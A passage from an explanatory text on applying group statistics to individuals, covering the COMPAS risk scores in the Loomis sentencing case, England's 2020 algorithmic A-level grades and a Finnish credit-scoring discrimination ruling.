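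Finding out how often people with a score of 8 reoffend requires following them over time. In *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, Lansing (2012) tracked 16,303 probation cases that began in 2009, counting any new felony or misdemeanour arrest within two years.

| COMPAS decile | Label | Cases | Arrested again within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1,634 | 9.1% |
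| 2 | Low | 1,156 | 16.1% |
| 3 | Low | 1,513 | 19.1% |
| 4 | Low | 1,757 | 22.8% |
| 5 | Medium | 1,465 | 28.1% |
| 6 | Medium | 1,595 | 33.1% |
| 7 | Medium | 1,661 | 36.4% |
| 8 | High | 1,694 | 42.6% |
| 9 | High | 1,797 | 52.6% |
| 10 | High | 2,031 | 64.1% |

Of every 100 people with a score of 8, about 43 were arrested again, so anyone who reads "8 out of 10" as "80% likely" nearly doubles the true rate. The base rate was 34%, so learning that someone has an 8 should raise the estimate by less than nine percentage points. Even among people with a 10, more than a third had no new arrest.

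The scale separates people by risk. People who scored 10 were arrested again seven times as often as those who scored 1. If we randomly pick one person who was arrested again and one who wasn't, the person who was arrested again has the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

As with the lender's borrowers, narrower groups have different rates. In New York, 40.9% of people convicted under the state's penal law were arrested again, compared with 15.9% of those convicted under its traffic law, most of them for drink-driving. Lansing found that the scale substantially overestimated the risk for some of the traffic cases and for people in their mid-forties or older.

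Northpointe's guide gives an example of how much age can matter. A man of 51, first arrested at 33, has been arrested for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. His history of violence puts him in the top decile, but his score for risk of future violence is only 3. If he had the same list of arrests but were 25 and had been 16 at the first, the score would be 8. The difference comes from what Northpointe learned about other people of those ages.

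### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013 and charged him with five offences. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea deal allowed the judge to take them into account at sentencing.

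The report for the judge included a COMPAS chart with three bars, all high, for risk before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It also included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The score ranked Loomis against a norm group, but the judge presented it as a finding about him as an individual. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk tools. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

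At a later hearing, a defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process (fair legal procedure). He said he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the weights secret, and he objected that the tool took his gender into account. He also argued that the judge had used data about a group, when he had a right to an individualised sentence based on his own crime and character.

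The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, the justices replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report, such as his 12 earlier arrests. That would help him find a mistake in his record but not in the formula. On gender, they reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. On individualised sentencing, they agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but said that a judge who also weighed other factors would have more information to help fit the sentence to the person.

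### Five cautions

The court ordered that every presentence report with a COMPAS score list the limits on the score's use, along with five cautions. One caution is that Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. This caution is accurate, but a judge can do little in response except trust the score less.

Another caution in the warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The justices cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of about 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the finding. The caution includes no guidance on how far, if at all, a judge should adjust a particular defendant's score.

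Judges must also be told that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, that nobody has completed a validation study in Wisconsin, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. The lack of a Wisconsin study is the easiest problem to fix, and the justices wanted the wording updated once one was done. Judges must also be told that Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. This matters because judges also sentence people to punish them and to deter others, and a forecast of reoffending doesn't show how much punishment someone deserves.

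The remaining caution is that scores built from group data can identify "groups of high-risk offenders" but "not a particular high-risk individual". This was the court's main safeguard against misreading the score, and the justices took its wording almost unchanged from a 2012 guide by Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS. Northpointe had used it to explain to probation officers why someone with no violent record might get a high score for violence.

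The statement is true, but the score can still be relevant to the person being sentenced, as Mossman's story of the penny jars showed.

The cautions' larger fault is that they leave out any reoffending rate and any explanation that the score is a rank. A judge could read all five and still think that an 8 means an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe's guide may also have become less helpful on this point. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) cites the legal scholar Leah Wisser, who found that the guide's section on understanding the score disappeared between 2012 and 2017. The same paper repeats Wisser's criticism that the court mistook COMPAS for a measure of individual risk. The criticism seems unfair to the justices, who repeatedly wrote the opposite, but it fits what the sentencing judge told Loomis.

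### Considered but not determinative

Under the ruling, judges may use a COMPAS score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also cannot be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether community supervision would be safe and effective. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

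These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who finds that a defendant facing prison could not live safely in the community will probably imprison them. Loomis's judge had cited the risk tools as a reason for ruling out probation. The justices accepted this because the judge later said the sentence would have been the same anyway, and they concluded that the score had received "little or no weight".

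A score is useful to a judge only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it has determined the outcome in the ordinary sense. Suppose the rest of the file could justify either probation or a year in prison, and the judge chooses probation if the score is low and prison if it is high. The judge has arguably obeyed the Loomis ruling, because other reasons independently support either sentence, yet the score has decided whether the person goes to prison. The ruling bars sentences that depend on a score alone, but it does not clearly stop a score from deciding a close case.

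Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the point in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction does not help in a close case, where the judge does both. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the sentence. She also noted that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, although the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

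Letting judges consider the score is consistent with the warning if the warning means only that a score places someone in a group with a certain rate of reoffending. Judges can then reasonably treat the score as one piece of evidence among several. If the warning meant that a score carries no information about the person, they would have no reason to consider it. The justices applied the caution unevenly, though. They recommended COMPAS for identifying low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, but group data cannot identify a particular low-risk individual either. In New York, about one in six people in the low-risk band was arrested again within two years.

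Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the court eased its own worries without reducing the harm the tool might do, because it left judges to correct for the tool's weaknesses. The strength of this objection depends on how well judges can correct for them.

### The legal position since 2016

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, as *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) notes. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) lists the Wisconsin ruling as binding on all the state's trial courts and its intermediate appeal court. Northpointe's successor, Equivant, announced the decision under the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", but also quoted the condition that judges observe the court's limitations and cautions.

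Indiana's Supreme Court had taken a similar position before *Loomis*, in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). It allowed judges to use risk scores in deciding how someone serves a sentence, but not as aggravating or mitigating circumstances or to set the sentence's overall length. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses *Loomis* alongside *Malenchik*, and contrasts *Malenchik* with *Rhodes v. State*, a decision of Indiana's Court of Appeals. When the Wisconsin court ruled, Kentucky already required sentencing judges to consider risk assessments, and several other states allowed it.

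### Whether scores improve on unaided judgement

The best defence of risk scores is that judges have to estimate risk anyway, and may do it worse without help. The Wisconsin justices worried about decisions left to "a judge's intuition". Some experimental evidence supports this defence. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 Americans, recruited online, to estimate the chance that defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested. Each assessed 25 real defendants, and some also saw the forecasts of a risk tool about as accurate as COMPAS.

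The experimenters scored each forecast by subtracting its squared error from 1, so a perfect forecast scored 1. People without the tool averaged 0.756, and people with it averaged 0.786. The tool also reduced false alarms, where someone predicted a violation that did not happen, from 17.7% to 14.8%. The tool alone did better than both groups, with an average of 0.807 and a false alarm rate of 10.1%.

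The court's plan depends on judges knowing when to disregard a score, but people in the experiment were poor at this. Northpointe expected staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Participants departed from its forecast 59% of the time, and their changes tended to make the forecast less accurate, with worse results the more confident they were.

Green and Chen also measured how far the tool moved people's estimates for each defendant:

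$$I=\frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

Here $c$ is the average estimate of people who did not see the tool's forecast, $t$ is the average estimate of people who did, and $r$ is the forecast. If people estimate 30% on average without the forecast and 42% with it, and the forecast is 50%, the tool's influence is 0.6. When the forecast was higher than people's unaided estimate, the tool's influence averaged 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. A tool can therefore affect racial groups differently through how people respond to it as well as through errors in its forecasts.

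Better forecasts also do not guarantee better decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran a larger experiment with 2,140 laypeople. Some estimated the risk that defendants posed, while others decided whether to release them, and only part of each group saw a score. Green and Chen used the estimates to compare decisions about defendants who seemed equally risky. People who saw scores became more sensitive to increases in risk, and simulations based on their decisions showed a 1.9% increase in the racial disparity in detention. In a similar test with government home-improvement loans, scores made people more cautious at every level of risk and reduced lending by 8.3%. Scores can therefore change how much weight people give to risk, as well as how large they think the risk is.

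Both experiments used laypeople, but judges have been studied too. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a hypothetical case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one, although it contained the same information about both.

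The three researchers suggest that judges normally see poverty as a reason to blame someone less, but start to see it as a sign of future crime when a score draws their attention to risk. If so, a warning about group data would not solve the problem, because the score would have changed how judges interpret the defendant's poverty. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation. As Green and Chen point out, the judges may have given more weight to risk, or they may have changed their estimates of it.

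In real courts, judges often don't follow risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring risk assessments for all pretrial release decisions. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen report that the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. The study they cite found no effect on racial disparities. Green and Chen also reviewed evidence from other places and found that judges often overrode recommendations to release people. Several studies found that racial disparities in detention grew, partly because judges treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white defendants.

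This evidence concerns bail, so it may not apply to sentencing, and other changes in the courts could have affected the Kentucky figures. Still, it suggests judges do not simply defer to scores. A warning against trusting scores too much may do little good where judges already ignore low ones, and it could give them another reason to do so.

Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Judges might therefore get much the same benefit from a simple formula that defendants could inspect.

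### A direct test of the warning

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warning on 878 American laypeople with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warning changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but it did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Putting the warning in plainer language, or adding that the tool's predictions were not very accurate, produced essentially the same results.

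One might expect this from the content of the warning. Readers learn that a score may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low for the defendant in front of them. They have a reason to be less confident but no information that would help them make a better decision.

Judges might respond differently, especially at sentencing, and a trial in real courts could test this. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a similar trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that Lum and colleagues examined in Kentucky. Court employees gave judges the tool's scores only when the case number ended in an even digit. Courts could test the *Loomis* warning in the same way, by attaching it to some reports and replacing it in others with the reoffending rate for the defendant's score.

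## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In August 2020, about 275,000 students in England received A-level grades without sitting the exams. Students usually take A levels at 18, and universities use the grades to choose applicants. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. For most classes, a statistical model calculated how many of each grade the school would get, and these were assigned to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. Each student's personal result was therefore a grade taken from a forecast for the group.

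### What the model had to preserve

The government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to keep the grade distribution, as far as possible, similar to that of previous years. Ofqual explained how it did so in a technical report published on results day, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

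For every student in every subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers thought the student would most likely have achieved and the student's rank in the class. Ofqual trusted the ranks more than the grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predicted grades were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low, but students with higher predictions generally did better.

The teachers' grades for 2020 were higher than the 2019 results. They would have given an A* to 13.9% of entries, up from 7.7%, and an A or better to 37.7%, up from 25.2%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using these grades unchanged would have penalised students whose teachers had been cautious.

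### From a school's past results to a student's grade

Ofqual called its method the Direct Centre Performance model ("centre" is the exam system's word for a school or college). The model handled each subject at each centre separately.

The model started with the school's own past results. For most A levels, it used those from 2017 to 2019 to calculate the share of students who had achieved each grade or better.

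It then adjusted those shares if this year's students were stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Ofqual sorted students into ten bands by their average results in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16, and counted how often students in each band went on to get each A-level grade nationally. In the example in Ofqual's report, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 9.2% of the second band and 0.5% of the fifth. Applying these national rates to the school's past students and to its current ones gives two forecasts, and the difference between them is the adjustment:

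$$P = c + r\,(q-p)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the school's past students who got a given grade or better, $p$ is the share forecast for those past students, $q$ is the share forecast for this year's students and $P$ is the final predicted share. The number $r$ is the share of students with a usable GCSE record in this year's group or the past years' group, whichever is lower, so missing records reduce the adjustment.

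The teachers' ranking then determined which students got each grade. If the model predicted that 8% of a class of 35 would get an A*, the three top-ranked students got one, because 8% of 35 is 2.8, which rounds to three.

The last step controlled the national grade totals. The model gave each student an artificial mark, spacing students evenly within each grade, and the exam boards then set national grade boundaries on those marks. The even spacing was necessary because a ranking shows the order of students but not how far apart they are.

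Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor basis for a forecast. It measured size as the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, of the number of students in the 2020 class ($a$) and in the past entry ($b$). When this was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended the teachers' grades with the forecast, and above 15 the teachers' grades had no effect. Based on 2019 entries, about four in five A-level results would come from the forecast and the ranking alone.

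### The best student in a class of 20

Imagine a school where 60 students took a subject between 2017 and 2019 and none got an A*. This year there are 20, which gives a harmonic mean of 30, so the teachers' grades do not count. To keep the sums simple, suppose all 60 past students were in the fifth GCSE band, as are 19 of the current ones. The twentieth, Maya, is in the top band. Her teachers have ranked her first and given her an A*. With Ofqual's example rates and complete GCSE records, the model produces these figures:

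| Grade or better | School's past share | Adjustment (points) | Prediction | Students out of 20 | Grades awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0 |
| A | 10% | +3.6 | 13.6% | 2.7 | 3 |
| B | 35% | +3.4 | 38.4% | 7.7 | 8 |
| C | 70% | +2.0 | 72.0% | 14.4 | 14 |
| D | 90% | +0.7 | 90.7% | 18.1 | 18 |
| E | 98.3% | +0.1 | 98.4% | 19.7 | 20 |

Maya gets an A. The model predicts 0.4 of an A* for the class, which rounds down to none. Her artificial mark is 594 and an A* starts at 600, so she could still get one if the exam boards lowered the national boundary by six marks. Nothing about her own work can raise her grade, because she is already ranked first.

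Maya's GCSE results raise the grades of two classmates. If she had been in the fifth band like everyone else, the class would have received two As instead of three, and seven grades of B or better instead of eight. The third-ranked student would then have received a B instead of an A, and the eighth-ranked student a C instead of a B. If a second student from the top band had joined the class, the prediction would have been 0.7 of an A*, which rounds up to one, and Maya would have received it.

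An A may still be the right grade for her. In Ofqual's example, 36% of students in her GCSE band got an A* and about 43% got an A. But the model would have given her the same A if she had been the best student in the country. Judging her by her school's record comes close to the ecological fallacy described earlier. The ranking was the only direct evidence about her, and it could not correct that judgement.

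The same arithmetic could also give a student at the bottom of the class a U, which is a fail. FFT Education Datalab (2020), an education research group, worked through the figures for a real but unnamed school with 27 students in one subject. Nobody there had received a U in the previous three years. The model predicted a U for 2.3% of the class, or about 0.6 of a student, and one student got a U.

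### How often the model was right

Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data and comparing the predictions with students' actual grades. It reported the share of predictions that were exactly right and the share that were within one grade.

| A-level subject | Students | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
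| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| Religious studies | 16,220 | 56.5% | 96.1% |
| Latin | 1,103 | 52.6% | 91.5% |
| Drama | 8,970 | 52.2% | 94.8% |

History had the highest proportion of exactly correct grades of any A level. In mathematics, about 33,000 students would have received the wrong grade. In its summary, Ofqual emphasised a more flattering measure, saying that in 51 of 55 subjects more than 90% of grades were within one grade of the correct one, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. But a grade that is one too low is a serious error for a student whose university place depends on an A.

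Ofqual pointed out that ordinary exams are unreliable too. It had previously measured how often examiners' marking led to the same grade as a senior examiner's, and the results fell in a similar range. Some of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the 2019 marking. But the model had an advantage in the test that it would not have in 2020.

Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual tested its model using the order of students' actual exam marks. The prediction therefore used part of the result it was meant to predict. With a perfect ranking, forecasting the right number of each grade in a class gives every student the correct grade. In real use, if a teacher ranks the true third-best student fourth in a class with three As, two students get the wrong grade even though the class totals are correct. The test mostly measured how well the model forecast a class's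 grade distribution, and Ofqual acknowledged in its report that the accuracy figures assume the schools' rankings were correct.

Ofqual also left the special rule for small classes out of the test, and thought this made some of the results too pessimistic. The omission could have affected the results for a subject like Latin, but it had little effect on those for mathematics, where the forecast alone set the distribution in 71% of schools.

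### The students Ofqual already knew about

Ofqual knew before results day that the model might work badly for very able students in average schools. It published its analysis of them that December, in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. The analysts first looked for students whose GCSE average was more than two standard deviations above their class's average. They kept those who ranked first or second in the class and whose calculated grade differed from the teacher's. That left 2,485 entries, or about 0.3% of the total. A second search, based on unusually high teachers' grades instead of GCSE results, found 2,272. Only 701 entries were on both lists.

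The analysts then examined some of these students individually. One ranked first of 25 and had an A* from the teachers, but the model gave an A. The teachers' grades for the whole class averaged only about a tenth of a grade above the model's, so there was little reason to think the teachers had exaggerated, and Ofqual thought the student had probably lost out. Another student ranked first of 37 and fell from an A* to a C. The teachers' grades for that class averaged more than a full grade above the model's. Ofqual thought some reduction was appropriate but could not tell how much.

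Ofqual decided not to correct such grades in advance because its cut-offs were arbitrary and it feared raising grades that were already right while missing others that were wrong. It left these students to rely on appeals. Wrong grades were hard to identify, because a student who would have got the A* could have the same GCSE results, ranking and teacher's grade as one who would have narrowly missed it.

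The 0.3% does not estimate how many grades were wrong. Some of the students on the lists probably got the right grade, and the searches could not find students whose ability didn't show in either their GCSEs or their teacher's grade. The 2019 test suggests that far more of the wrong grades went to ordinary students, who had no obvious grounds for complaint.

Ofqual considered predicting each student's grade from that student's own GCSE results, but rejected this because the correlation between GCSE and A-level results, 0.57 to 0.71, was too weak to decide an individual's grade. This was sensible, but a school's past results are also a weak guide to one student. Individual differences entered the model only through the ranking, which put students in order but could not show that this year's best student was better than any the school had taught before.

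### What "calculated grade" told students

Ofqual called the results "calculated grades". The name was accurate, since the grades came from a calculation and not an exam, but it did not specify whose results were used. A student could reasonably think their grade was based on their own coursework and mock exams, when in a large class the available grades depended largely on the school's past results.

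The label "calculated grade" also covered two different things, because in a very small class it was simply the teacher's grade. In 2019, 73% of students who took both mathematics and further mathematics, a harder subject with smaller classes, got a higher grade in mathematics. In 2020 the figure fell to 57%, because more of the further mathematics grades came from teachers, who tended to be optimistic.

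Ofqual's stated aims encouraged people to read the grades as judgements of individual students. It wanted students to get the grades they would most likely have achieved, and those grades to have the same value as in any other year. Universities and employers would see the usual letters and treat them as they normally did. A label that stressed the uncertainty would have made that harder, which may be why Ofqual didn't say more about it. It could still have told students that, in many subjects, the model had matched the exact grade in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

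In a privacy impact statement explaining how it had complied with data protection law, however, Ofqual (2020) said that it did not profile individual candidates but did "profile the centre". This describes the model well, and it fits poorly with the idea that each grade was a prediction about one student.

The statement also addressed Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, discussed in the next section, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Ofqual argued that the grades were not solely automated, because teachers supplied the grades and rankings and exam board officers checked the results before approving them. The ranking was a human contribution, since the model never changed it. The teachers' grades are a weaker argument, because they had no effect in large classes, so no teacher there could decide that a student deserved an A*. The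 officers' checks covered whole subjects, some individual schools and any results that looked anomalous. Maya's A would not have looked anomalous, because it matched her school's best past results.

Schools also had trouble checking the calculation. The exam boards sent them reports on how they had reached the grades, but FFT Education Datalab found that the reports left out the GCSE data and the national rates behind the adjustment. A school could see that its share of A*s had fallen but could not confirm why.

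### Results day and the withdrawal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's for 39.1% of the 718,276 entries, usually by one grade. It was the same for 58.7% and higher for 2.2%.

The national totals were close to what the education secretary had asked for. The share of entries with an A or better rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 27.6%, mainly because of the teachers' grades in small classes. Ofqual also looked at students' sex, ethnicity and social background, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

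But some types of school gained more than others. At independent (fee-paying) schools, the share of entries with an A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 48.6%. It rose by 2.0 points at state comprehensives, to 21.8%, and by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, to 20.8%. Ofqual noted that such changes vary by type of school in any year. The rule for small classes is still a likely cause, since colleges tend to teach popular subjects in large groups. Results by subject fit this explanation. The share with an A or better rose by 16.5 points in music, where most schools had very small classes, and by 0.2 points in sociology, where most had large ones.

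Students, parents and teachers objected strongly, and Ofqual dropped the model within a week. It told the exam boards to reissue every A-level result as the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. GCSE students received their results on the same basis on 20 August. The planned appeals process for unusual students never ran. Ofqual later apologised for the distress.

### Fairness between schools and fairness to students

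The case for the model is stronger than the public reaction suggests. At one school described by Ofqual, 48.5% of biology students had received an A or A* over the previous three years, but in 2020 the teachers gave every biology student one of those grades. The school may have had an exceptional year, but Ofqual had no way to confirm it. Accepting such grades everywhere would leave equally able students from more cautious schools competing for the same university places with lower grades.

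Exam results can also surprise teachers. Ofqual's study of unusual students cites research by Dhillon (2005) on about 61,000 A-level results, 8.8% of which were at least two grades away from the teacher's prediction. In 2020, about 3.5% of calculated grades were that far from the teacher's grade, so by this measure the model produced fewer surprises than a normal exam season.

The comparison leaves out the reason for the surprise. A student who does badly in an exam has written a paper that someone can mark again, but Maya had no paper, and she got an A because nobody at her school had done better in three years. Ofqual itself concluded that people rejected even one-grade differences because students had had no chance to show what they could do.

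The model was better suited to keeping national results stable, as the government had asked, than to giving each student the right grades. Like the lender's calibrated figures, its forecasts could be right in total and wrong for particular people. Accurate totals were enough for a minister concerned with national results or a university planning its total intake, but a student with only one set of A-level grades needed those grades to be right.

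The replacement caused the opposite problem by making some grades too high. Because students kept the higher of the two grades, at least 37.7% of entries received an A or better, a rise of at least 12.5 percentage points in one year. Maya got her A*, but so did students whose teachers had been too generous, and an equally able student with a cautious teacher could still be left with an A.

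## Credit scores and the demand for an individual assessment

In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender that had judged a loan applicant by how other people had paid their bills. The tribunal held that lenders must assess the applicant's own finances. But every credit score relies on other people's records, just as Maya's exam grade depended on how earlier students at her school had done, so it is not obvious what an individual assessment would be.

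### The refusal in Finland

In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to justify its decision. It then explained that it had used a scoring service whose statistical methods do not consider the creditworthiness of individual applicants, and agreed that this might seem unfair. The explanation described the score accurately, but he received it only after the refusal and only because he asked.

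The company had checked its own records and the credit register and found no payment defaults. It had not asked about his income or financial situation. It relied instead on a score based on his gender, age, first language and place of residence. The scoring system calculated how common bad credit records were in each group and gave points accordingly, so men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

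Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. In March 2018 the tribunal found that Svea Ekonomi had discriminated on several grounds at once and prohibited the practice. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), the tribunal also set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, which the company would have to pay only if it did not change its policy within six months. The company's country manager told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that lenders commonly used similar scoring systems. He also said the company would appeal, but it never did, so the ruling is final.

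Sargeant and Magnusson discuss the tribunal's view of each trait in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024):

| Trait | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Gender | EU law prohibits its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | Using it separates people along ethnic lines without a compelling reason |
| Age | It might be relevant when assessing young people, but the company had not used it that way |
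| Place of residence | The company had not shown that data about an area prove anything about one resident's ability to repay |

The 2018 discrimination ruling is easy to confuse with an April 2019 order against the same company, which concerned personal data and what the company told people. Another official, the Data Protection Ombudsman, issued that order after a different customer complained. He was 83 and had also wanted building supplies on credit, according to GDPR Register's *Finnish Data Protection Authority started investigation upon a data subject's complaint*. The ombudsman held that a fixed upper age limit was unacceptable because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that the company also had to explain the logic of its automated decision to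 him.

### What the points measured

Svea Ekonomi's points had a statistical weakness apart from any question of fairness. They reflected how many people in a group had bad credit records, but the company already knew that this applicant had a clean one. Suppose 10% of men and 6% of women have bad records. A man with a clean record is not among the 10%, so the useful figure for him is the share of men with clean records who later default. That might be 3%, compared with 2% for women with clean records. Groups with more bad records may well have more new defaults later, but the gap in bad records does not measure the gap in new defaults.

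The tribunal's reason was broader and would apply even to a well-made score. It agreed that lenders may investigate creditworthiness, but said this means assessing the applicant's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. A lender that decides solely on a model of other people's behaviour has not made that assessment. The tribunal also said Svea Ekonomi should have considered spending, debts, guarantees and type of employment contract.

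However, a lender can use most of these facts to predict repayment only by relying on other people's records, as with the invented borrower's steady job. Gender and age are also facts about the applicant. An "individual" fact therefore can't be defined simply as one that is true of the applicant, or as one that a lender can interpret without statistics.

A lender can also use someone's own history as crudely as it uses gender. In 2025 Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, examined how lenders assess applicants for unsecured consumer credit. Its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that most of these lenders refuse new credit to anyone with a recorded payment default. This puts a person who missed one bill while in hospital in the same group as a person who has ignored ten. FIN-FSA reminded lenders that a default is not an absolute barrier, and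 that they must consider how many defaults an applicant has and the reasons for them.

Unlike the other facts, income and spending can show whether someone can afford a loan without any data on other borrowers. Someone who earns 1,600 euros a month and has to spend 1,550 cannot afford an instalment of 100 euros, assuming their income and spending stay the same. The tribunal's reason is strongest for these facts, since Svea Ekonomi had judged the man's ability to pay without asking what he earned. It is weaker for credit history, which describes his own conduct, because a lender still needs other people's records to make a forecast from it.

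Sargeant and Magnusson suggest a different test, under which a feature is legitimate if it would belong in a true model of what produces the outcome. Hair length may correlate with gender, but it plays no part in whether someone repays a loan. A postcode belongs in a model of flood damage but probably not in one of academic merit. This test rules out accidental correlations, although nobody has the true model to check against. It also cannot explain all of the law. As they point out, British law prohibits less favourable treatment based on a protected characteristic such as sex, even where the difference in risk is real, with certain exceptions. For example, British lenders may use age to price risk.

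### Treating someone as an individual

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that judgements which look individual also rest on generalisations, only less visibly. One example was the rule that American airline pilots had to retire at 60. An airline could test each pilot's health instead, but the results would matter only because of what had happened to other people with similar results. On this view, the choice is between coarser and finer generalisations, and a coarse one can be reasonable if the finer one costs too much or leads to too many mistakes. Schauer accepted that there can be good reasons to forbid some accurate generalisations, such as those about race.

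If Schauer is right, a demand to be treated as an individual cannot be a demand for judgement without statistics. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *We Are All Different*, proposed that treating someone as an individual means taking into account all the relevant information that is reasonably available. On this view, a lender can use group rates and still treat people as individuals, provided it does not ignore other relevant facts it could easily obtain.

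Whether Svea Ekonomi failed this test depends on what information was reasonably available in 2015. Sargeant and Magnusson note that detailed checks are difficult when a shopper wants credit for a single online purchase. But the company could at least have asked the man about his income. The difficulty of checking is also a weaker excuse now, because all the lenders in FIN-FSA's review used Finland's Positive Credit Register, which holds data on people's incomes and existing loans. However, more individual assessment reduces applicants' privacy, since the lender has to know more about their finances.

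Another philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson (2013), emphasised choice in *Treating People as Individuals*. He argued that anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to evidence of how that person has used their autonomy to shape their life. They must also avoid judging the person's choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose. This account fits the Finnish case well, because the man's gender and first language outweighed his clean record, which was evidence of his own conduct. It also explains why payment history seems more individual than age, although both are statistical predictors. It fits less well with income, which the tribunal wanted lenders to consider even though many people have little choice about how much they earn.

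Both accounts would allow a lender to use gender alongside better information. Svea Ekonomi could have asked about income and weighed the man's record heavily, and still deducted a few points because he was male. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman told MTV Uutiset that asking an applicant's gender is not a problem in itself, as long as the decision does not rest mainly on prohibited grounds. This position resembles the rule in *Loomis* that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, and it has the same problem in close cases, where a few points decide the result.

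### A true generalisation about women

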